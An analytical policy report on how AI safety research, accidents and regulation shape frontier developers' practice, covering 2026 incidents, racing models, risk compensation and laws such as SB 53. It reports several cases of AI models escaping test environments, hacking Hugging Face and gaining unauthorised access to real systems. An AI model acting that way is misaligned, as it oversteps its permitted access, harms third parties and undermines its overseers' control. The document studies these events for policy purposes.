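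OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The company had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it still had a recent model to sell. The accidents may also have made the company stricter. By August, OpenAI required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour than it had before the attack, so the same test results might not have stopped a release in June.

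Several of the new measures were still in force in November, but four months is a short time, and the burden of the measures will keep growing as OpenAI uses more computing power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the measures slow down releases and that the company trains its frontier models without live access to the internet. It explains that OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. The attack thus led mainly to better containment and monitoring, which limit what a misaligned model can do.

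In July, Anthropic also reported three accidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It changed its alignment and security work over the following month and planned an independent review with METR.

On this evidence, accidents changed what developers did more than published research did, at least when the changes were expensive. The comparison is somewhat unfair to research, because an accident leads to a dated announcement, while a paper may change how engineers think over several years without anyone recording it. Accidents are also a poor way to learn about catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack was small enough for OpenAI to stop and study, but the company might not be able to do the same after an accident involving a much more capable system. Companies also learn mostly about the fault that caused an accident, whereas researchers can look for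 faults that have not yet hurt anyone.

### An idea that waited for an accident

The history of safety cases suggests how research and accidents can together change practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A nuclear plant operator, for example, has to explain what could go wrong and why the protections are sufficient. An AI developer could do the same before training or releasing a model.

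Researchers on public salaries helped adapt safety cases to AI. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) introduces an October 2024 report, written with UK AISI and others, on how a developer could argue that a model is not hiding its abilities and pursuing goals of its own. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, argues more generally that safety cases could help developers show decision-makers that their systems are safe, and lists open research questions.

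OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026, nearly two years after Apollo's report and two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The paper said developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing a certain type of frontier training run. It treated full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

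Public research may have prepared the method, and the accident may have persuaded OpenAI to use it. The dates fit, and the British researchers were well known to the company. But OpenAI could have borrowed the idea directly from aviation and nuclear power, which its introduction mentions and where engineers have used safety cases for decades. Showing that the public work mattered would require finding parts of OpenAI's guidelines that came from the AI research and not from the older industries.

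### When developers act on findings

Developers adopt findings most readily when they gain from doing so. Training models on human feedback made them easier to sell, and repairing a security fault protected customers and the company's reputation. Developers are also more likely to adopt a finding that comes with a clear remedy. Engineers can start fixing a particular safeguard as soon as a report shows that it fails, but a paper arguing that future models may become deceptive gives them nothing they can fix right away.

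Personal contact and access seem to matter too. The government testers worked with unreleased systems and spoke to the companies' engineers every week, sometimes every day. The paper on written reasoning had authors who worked at the companies they hoped to influence. Academics who publish a result and wait for developers to notice have neither advantage.

Developers are less willing to make changes that could put them behind competitors. OpenAI accepted long delays only after an accident or an alarming test result, and said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also did not know whether other developers had comparable standards, according to InfoCom. A company can accept such a disadvantage for a few weeks or months, but a longer one is harder to justify if rivals keep going. Developers therefore seem unlikely to voluntarily adopt an alignment method that would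 put them at a large, permanent disadvantage, however good the research behind it.

Very little of this evidence concerns public grants. OpenAI paid for the work on human feedback and for most of its own monitoring research. Government staff contributed to the security repairs, the nuclear classifier and the early work on safety cases. The public record does not show that a grant to outside researchers changed a frontier developer's practice in any of these cases.

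Evidence that developers adopt grant-funded methods is missing partly because the grants are new. Many of the Alignment Project's teams have not finished their work. UK AISI's earlier scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, selected 20 projects. The institute lists them as under way and reports no use of their results by developers, but the scheme aimed to make society more resilient, for example in banking and energy, so developers were not always the intended users. The missing evidence therefore does not prove that grants fail, but it means that nobody can give a measured figure for the share of grant-funded methods that developers will adopt.

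A funder could start collecting that evidence now. The institute's Challenge Fund already asks applicants for "clear pathways to impact". It could also ask them to name the practice they hope to change, record what each developer does before the project starts, and check again a year or two after it ends. UK AISI has an advantage over most research funders because its testers already talk to the companies' engineers and could tell them about findings that would otherwise stay in a journal.

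## What cheaper safety does when developers are racing

Even if every developer adopts a new alignment method, the danger may not fall by as much as the method makes possible. A developer can accept the old level of danger and build a more powerful system sooner, rather than use the method to build the same system more safely. Economists call it risk compensation when a safety measure makes an activity less dangerous and people respond by taking more risk.

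The idea comes from road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, as *Notes on risk compensation* recounts. Many later studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, have found little or no such effect. But the evidence for it seems especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock car series, where driving slightly faster can win the race. AI developers are racing too, so the NASCAR result is hard to dismiss.

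### How a breakthrough can leave the risk unchanged

In a hypothetical race, two developers compete for a market worth $10 billion to the winner, and a disaster would cost each of them $30 billion. Each can release a cautious version of its system or a bold one that performs better but is twice as dangerous. A public programme then finds a method that halves the danger of both versions and gives the method to both developers.

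| | Cautious version | Bold version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning against a cautious rival | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of causing a disaster, before the breakthrough | 4% | 8% |
| Expected profit, before | $3.6 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Chance of causing a disaster, after the breakthrough | 2% | 4% |
| Expected profit, after | $4.3 billion | $4.6 billion |

The profit figures leave out the chance that the rival causes a disaster, but including it would not change either company's choice. Before the breakthrough, both companies release the cautious version. Afterwards the bold version is more profitable, so both switch to it, and each again wins half the time. The programme has made AI more powerful but no safer, because each company still has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each company's expected profit is also unchanged, at $3.6 billion.

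Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) offer a general model of this problem in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. The model starts from a curve that shows the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. Each developer picks a point on the curve, knowing that better performance improves its chance of beating the others and that it would lose the benefit if a disaster occurred.

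A safety breakthrough makes a system safer at a given level of performance. A developer that keeps its performance the same gets the full reduction in risk. But systems that were too dangerous to release before may now be worth the risk, and a developer that doesn't release them could lose to one that does. Seat belts and bicycle helmets usually keep some of their benefit even after people respond by taking more risks, but in the model, competition can eliminate the benefit entirely.

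The result changes if developers are already near what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where any further improvement is prohibitively expensive. They cannot trade a safety gain for more performance, so the gain lowers the risk. Safety research may therefore help most when developers are careless, because they are already going as fast as they can. Moderately careful developers could still go faster, and a small safety gain may persuade them to do so. Total safety might then start to rise only once alignment is cheap enough for them to reach the boundary.

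A breakthrough can even increase the total risk, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers restrictive and unlikely to apply in practice. The model also treats the boundary as fixed. If a safety method helps researchers build more capable systems, as training on human feedback arguably did, the boundary moves and developers can trade some of the added safety for capability after all.

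### Safety, performance and the chance of winning

How much of a gain developers can spend depends on how strongly performance conflicts with safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put this conflict into equations. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance:

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

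performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

chance of winning = own performance ÷ total performance of all developers

Safety here means the odds against causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are. The exponents α and β are elasticities, which determine how quickly results grow with computing power. At 0.5, a developer needs four times the computing power to double the result. The tradeoff parameter θ determines how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe, so a high θ means a high alignment tax.

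The winner receives a fixed prize unless somebody causes a disaster, in which case nobody receives the prize and every developer suffers a loss. Each developer chooses its spending to do as well as it can, given what the others spend.

In the equations, multiplying all of a developer's computing power by c multiplies its safety by c^(α − θβ). The table shows the effect of doubling that computing power when both elasticities are 0.5 and the initial chance of avoiding disaster is 90 percent.

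| Tradeoff parameter θ | Safety multiplied by | New chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2^(−0.25) = 0.84 | 88.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2^0.25 = 1.19 | 91.5% |

When θ is 1.5, a developer that doubles its safety work along with everything else still becomes more dangerous. The threshold is α/β, which is 1 in this example. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, making computing power more expensive improves safety if θ is above the threshold and reduces it if θ is below. They could not prove this algebraically, so they solved the model for many combinations of values and checked that the pattern held.

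They study the price of computing power and do not model research grants, but a successful grant would plausibly either raise A in their equations, making safety work more productive, or lower θ. Suppose it doubles A. A developer that did no more safety work than before would have to raise its performance by a factor of 2^(1/θ) to cancel the whole gain in safety. When θ is 1.5, it would need 1.6 times the performance, which takes about 2.5 times the computing power. When θ is 0.5, it would need four times the performance and 16 times the computing power. A developer may find 2.5 times as much computing power within a year or two, but 16 times as much would be far harder to get in that time.

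In the same model, a government that subsidises computing power for a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes the outcome less safe, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. A very large subsidy can make the outcome safer. If no rival has a realistic chance of winning, the favoured developer can use its subsidised computing power for safety rather than speed. That result assumes the prize does not grow with performance. A company that profits from better AI even without rivals would still have a reason to hurry.

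### Three racing developers

In the main scenario of Gan's model of three racing developers, published in November 2026, the developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If a common rule held them all to the pace that is best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 percent.

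Going slower helps in this model because a developer builds up more safety knowledge before it reaches the most dangerous systems. A year of safety work at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. However, a slower developer also spends longer exposed to the danger at each stage.

Each developer compares that benefit with what it would lose by waiting. A developer that gets a year ahead of two level rivals raises its chance of winning the main prize from 33 to 55 percent. It also bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, since a catastrophe would destroy all three companies' stakes. Gan combines these motives in a hurdle, the reduction in danger that a month's delay must bring before a developer will accept it:

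racing hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or roughly 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, nobody gains or loses position, so the hurdle is just the discount rate, 0.25 percent. A racing developer therefore demands 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the group would.

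To model better research, Gan raises the safety yield, which is the amount of safety knowledge that a month of work produces, and keeps everything else the same.

| Safety yield | Catastrophe risk if speed stays the same | Risk after developers speed up | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 25 percent higher | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 50 percent higher | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
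| Twice as high | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |

When the yield rises by 25 percent, racing developers increase the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 61 percent. As a result, they lose 3 of the 12 percentage points they could have gained. Across the three higher yields, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit, leaving roughly two thirds to three quarters of it.

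Even a doubled yield leaves a 44 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 6 percent under a common rule. But to get down to 6 percent, developers would have to cut capability research to 0.06 percent of their computing power and accept a delay of more than four years. If the rule may delay them by no more than 12 months, the lowest possible chance of catastrophe is 47 percent, slightly worse than with a doubled yield and no rule. Even a year's delay needs political agreement, and nobody knows whether money could double the yield or how much it would take.

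In the model, a rule that raised every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, without limiting speed, would still leave a 53.6 percent chance of catastrophe. The developers would put all their remaining computing power into capability research and leave none for customers, because the model does not count income from customers among their goals. No real company could run like that for long, so real developers may have less room to speed up than those in the model.

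Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still decides how fast to go and gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits could lead companies to do more safety work, but the 53.6 percent result shows how much danger could remain. Writing the same commitments into law would not slow the race either, unless the law also restricted speed. The model does not represent the audits themselves, so it cannot show how well they would find problems.

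A company that slowed down on its own would not achieve much either. If one of the three cut its capability research to the common rule's level, the others would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring.

Although sharing safety findings lets all developers go faster, sharing capability findings could slow them down. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is more a benchmark than a plan, because real companies publish late, keep some work private, and have foreign rivals that would also read the findings.

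### Where the figures come from and where they fail

The 75 percent, the 18 months and the three companies are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the competition to produce that share. The model can show what would follow from a race at this speed, but it gives no independent evidence that developers are racing this fast.

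If the race carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers that to 3.8 percent. The rule still helps a great deal, but it now reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

The model stops working as intended if the risk in a full-speed race is below about 12 percent, because developers would then spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a prize for arriving first. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the risk in general. Gan reasonably argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher, but readers who think the survey figures also apply to such a race cannot use the main results.

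The model has a similar problem if the journey takes less than about 13 months. Each month near dangerous systems is then riskier, so hurrying reduces the exposure, and developers don't settle on a half share at any strength of competition. If Gan instead keeps the main scenario's strength of competition, developers race as fast as the model allows. This case is plausible, because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the journey range from 9 to 18 months.

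The response to better research is also less regular than the table suggests. At three quarters of the normal yield, racing developers go to the maximum speed and the chance of catastrophe reaches 89 percent. At half the normal yield, Gan found no stable outcome in which all three behave alike. The developers have to pick one research share at the start and keep it, whereas real companies can react when a rival pulls ahead. An experiment published in July 2026 studied how people behave when they can react.

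### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people recruited online played companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more straight away. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the game. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

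The winner could still lose all earnings from the game in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

The choice is difficult because the payoff from playing safe depends on what the rival does. Over nine rounds, two players who always play safe earn 59 units each. A player who always chooses unsafe development against a safe rival can expect about 109 units when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 49 when it is 60 percent, and 12 when it is 90 percent. At the two higher risk levels, playing safe therefore earns more against a safe rival, but against a rival who never plays safe, it earns only about 5 units.

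Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the predictions failed. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. Unsafe development was common in every group, even at the 90 percent maximum.

In a later analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were roughly twice as high if a rival had chosen it in the previous round. Players who were ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices if both had just played safe. This second result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, so the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Both results are associations and cannot establish that one player's choice caused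 the other's.

The experiment can serve as a rough test of risk compensation, though it was not designed as one, because a lower maximum risk resembles a safer technology. People behaved the same whether the maximum was 90 or 60 percent, so none of the safety gain was lost. The main statistical comparisons suggest that the 10 percent group made somewhat more unsafe choices, but a caption in the paper gives the opposite result. Either way, most of the gain remained. To cancel the gain from lowering the maximum from 60 to 10 percent, players would have had to choose unsafe development six times as often, and they were already choosing it frequently.

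That is mildly good news for safety research. But a setback in this game hurt only the player who suffered it, while frontier developers impose much of the danger on other people and have far more at stake than online volunteers do. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. Their experiment cannot confirm that this would work, because every player had a rival and nobody played under weaker competition.

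### How much of the gain is likely to survive

Risk compensation can happen even without a rival. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single developer that values capability, C, and wants to avoid a catastrophe. Outsiders do an amount of safety work, S, and the chance of survival is e^(−C/S). The developer also places some value, k, on life without AI. Its best choice is C = S − k, so the chance of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)). If k is 1, doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 raises the risk of catastrophe from 39 to 53 percent. If S were no greater than k, the developer would release nothing. Similarly, if aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, there would be fewer crashes because hardly anyone would fly.

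Further improvements did make flying much safer, because airlines can gain only so much from recklessness. Flying as if crashes did not matter would save passengers a few minutes and a little money. According to the essay, compensation should be large when safety worries greatly limit what people can achieve, as in a motor race, and small when they don't, so it is probably partial in most cases. Developers also need time to respond, and the risk is lower in the meantime.

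A commenter on the essay doubted that AI developers were holding back at all. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety research can't speed them up and simply makes the outcome safer. The essay's author agreed that developers were showing little restraint at the time but thought this could well change. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and its cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that it has begun to change. If that model's alignment faults had been easy to fix, OpenAI would probably have released it. So the more cautious developers become, the more of any safety gain they can give up to move faster.

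Safety can also be part of what a company sells. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the advantages of reliable systems can change the outcome. In Jensen and colleagues' equations, θ can be low or even negative when only safe products do well. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy if it performed well but crashed. The same logic should apply to everyday faults in AI models, but much less to catastrophic risks that customers cannot see.

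A funder can choose projects whose safety benefits are harder for developers to trade for speed. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests improving the safety of systems that companies would release anyway, while avoiding work that mainly makes them less afraid to release much more powerful ones. It also recommends tests that show developers when a system is more dangerous than they believed. Unlike a new safety method, which may encourage developers to move faster, such tests give them a reason to slow down.

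Safety research reduces risk more when something else controls the pace of AI development. In a companion paper on how developers divide their computing power, Gan considers a regulator that shifts computing power from customers to safety without changing the date of any advance in capability. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the lower-risk version. Customers lose about 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the course of development.

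The value of slowing down also depends on research. When Gan sets the safety yield to zero, so that time brings no new safety knowledge, each month of delay only adds a month of exposure to dangerous systems. The racing developers would then not slow down, and the common rule would not require them to.

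## What binding rules can do that research money cannot

A grant can pay for a safer method, but it cannot make a developer use the method or slow down. Many supporters of regulation conclude that technical fixes cannot replace binding rules. They argue that developers may leave a known method unused, that one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and that only a rule can bind every developer at once.

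### Known safeguards that go unused

When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company already knew how to isolate and monitor them, and within weeks it was doing both much more thoroughly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, arguing that it should have acted sooner. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

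These are allegations, and OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That complaint may be fair, and it is also a reason to want a rule that covers every laboratory.

### One careless developer

Suppose three developers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and their failures are independent. The chance that all three avoid one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 27.1 percent. A new method then cuts the risk from any developer who uses it to 2 percent.

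| Developers using the method | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.9³ | 27.1% |
| Two | 1 − 0.98² × 0.9 | 13.6% |
| All three | 1 − 0.98³ | 5.9% |

Once two developers have adopted the method, getting the third to use it lowers the risk by another 7.7 percentage points. Further research that made the first two perfectly safe would lower it by only 3.6 points, because the third would still have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

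The failures may not be independent. In the extreme case, all three developers would fail in the same circumstances. The total risk would then stay at 10 percent after two of them adopted the method and drop to 2 percent only when the third did. The third developer would matter less if its models were too weak to cause a catastrophe.

A common rule can also leave the total risk higher than voluntary action would. Suppose legislators settle for a standard that brings each developer's risk down to 5 percent, and the two careful companies relax to the legal minimum. The total risk is 14.3 percent, slightly worse than when those two used the better method voluntarily. In this example, a rule has to bring each developer's risk below about 4.7 percent to do better than two willing companies.

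### Binding every developer at once

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield describe slowing AI development as a collective action problem that requires regulation because no company wants to slow down alone. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic.

Companies can try to solve the problem themselves. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed when Amodei proposed that American frontier developers slow down together. But either can change his mind without penalty, and each has reason to suspect that the other will. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the proposal, arguing that laboratories should shut if their experiments are unsafe and that developers face enormous liability if their models do damage.

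A major supplier could also impose safety requirements on most AI developers without a government rule. Nvidia, for example, could refuse to sell chips to developers that skip safety tests. But it would lose sales, and it would have less leverage over Google, which designs its own chips.

People who accept the argument still want very different rules. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt the development of more powerful general-purpose AI. Governments would monitor advanced chips to check compliance. Amodei wants tests and a waiting period but rejects a full pause. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants compulsory incident reports, liability rules and government authority to halt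 the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

Some companies now support stronger rules too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the state's safety law SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack.

### Duties to adopt safeguards

A rule can require every developer to use a particular safeguard. The existing laws mostly require each company to manage its own risks instead.

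California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). This makes a company's promises partly enforceable, but the company still decides what to promise, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

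The European Union's AI Act goes further for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must test the models, assess and reduce risks to society at large, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers a year later, by up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act lets developers choose most of their methods.

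### Disclosure and audits

Existing laws do more to require disclosure. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This covers a gap in rules about products, because a company can use a dangerous model in its own research for months before selling it.

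*SB 53* gives the public less information than it gives the state. According to the law firm O'Melveny, developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment. But the law exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from California's public records law. Secrecy may make companies more candid and hide security flaws from attackers, but it also stops outside researchers from checking the assessments or learning from the incidents.

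New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Audits should provide better evidence than a developer's own account, because an outsider examines the system. SB 53 does not require them. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so when a developer's information is insufficient or when the Commission suspects a serious risk.

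The proposed US FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Lau and colleagues report that Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of its two original sponsors, is rewriting it to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

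### Limits on speed

None of these duties controls how fast AI develops. The European Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but that does not stop a developer from training a more powerful one elsewhere. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four American proposals that would go further.

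| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Let the commerce secretary suspend development, release or internal use that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place |
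| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and let the government order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to find that the risk was imminent. That requirement could work for a model about to escape, but a race can become more dangerous over several years without any one month looking like an emergency. The shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act applies even later, after an incident.

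The superintelligence bill sets a limit in advance, so it depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, access secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's models had already gained unauthorised access to secured systems when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. The bill would cover existing models if meeting one criterion were enough, but if a system had to meet all of them, a developer could get close to the limit before the law applied.

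None of these proposals is law. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the new Congress. To override a veto, Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

A federal law could also remove protections by overriding stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan's revision would make the federal standard a minimum and leave stricter state laws in place.

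Technology companies want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads one of their trade groups, argues that inconsistent state rules are particularly expensive for smaller businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to remain free to respond to new risks. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia objected to a federal proposal to override state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

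### The White House accord and earlier promises

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four measures:

1. Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent them from accessing computer systems in unintended ways.
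2. Give an internal team the authority to check that these controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord calls for an outside audit, which SB 53 does not, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump described the accord as "morally binding", a description that adds no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also provides no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep every promise in the accord.

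Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's approach as corporate self-policing. In the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord is too new for anyone to measure compliance, but companies made similar promises to the White House in 2023. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on those promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using what the companies had made public. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The companies averaged only 17 percent on protecting the files that contain a trained model, and 11 of them scored zero on it.

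Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, where there are good reasons to keep details private. The scores also don't measure what the companies would have done without promising anything. But they do show that voluntary commitments work unevenly, which is a serious weakness when one careless developer can account for most of the danger.

A public promise can still have legal consequences. In his lawsuit, Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. If he wins, companies may take more care to keep such promises, or they may make fewer and vaguer ones. A company could not escape a direct legal duty by promising less.

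### What regulators would need to know

Governments may not have the knowledge they need to regulate AI. Clark and Hadfield argue that public rule-making is much slower than AI development and that governments cannot match the private sector's resources. In 2017, for example, Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion across all the fields it supports.

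The difficulty depends on the type of rule. The table takes four types from Clark and Hadfield and adds an AI example for each.

| Type of rule | Example for AI | What the regulator has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Keep agents under test off the internet | Which precautions work |
| Licensing | Obtain approval before a large training run | Whether the planned run is safe enough |
| Performance-based | Keep the chance of catastrophe below a set level | How large that chance is |
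| Management-based | Write a safety plan and follow it | Whether the plan is adequate |

A rule about a specific detail, such as whether a test system has an internet connection, is easy for a regulator to check but soon goes out of date. A limit on the chance of catastrophe would adapt to new technology, but nobody can measure that chance reliably. SB 53 mainly regulates how companies manage risk, so California can enforce it without solving alignment. However, a company can comply even if its plan is poor.

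A limit on speed, such as a waiting period before a company can use a new model, requires less technical knowledge than most of these rules. To enforce it, a regulator needs to know when the company finished the model and when it started using it, but not how the model works. Deciding how long the waiting period should be is harder than enforcing it.

Clark and Hadfield propose that governments set the required outcomes and make companies buy oversight from private regulators, which would compete to find better ways of achieving those outcomes. That could attract more money and expertise than a public agency has. But companies would prefer lenient regulators, so the government would have to police them and would still need a way to tell whether a model was safe.

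### Untested enforcement

SB 53 shows how a law can miss an event that people expected it to cover. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack was on computers. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, called the veto a mistake.

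The penalty is also small, at up to $1 million per violation for a large developer. Fines could add up for repeated violations, and bad publicity may cost more than the fine, but one fine would hardly matter to a company that expects to gain $100 million from an early release.

Bonta has turned to older and more general laws. His lawsuit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law. He wants $2,500 for each violation and a court order requiring monitoring and secure test environments (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). He also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Losing those profits could cost OpenAI far more than the fines.

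*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A research grant could make safeguards available, but a judge could order OpenAI to use them. However, the case began four months after the attack and may take years, and an order would bind only OpenAI. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without outside oversight, but that order would also leave its rivals free to continue.

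Getting information is difficult even for a state with legal powers. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, but when he sued, his office complained that the company still had not answered detailed questions about other incidents. He counted 80 known ones. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical reports and engaged constructively with his office.

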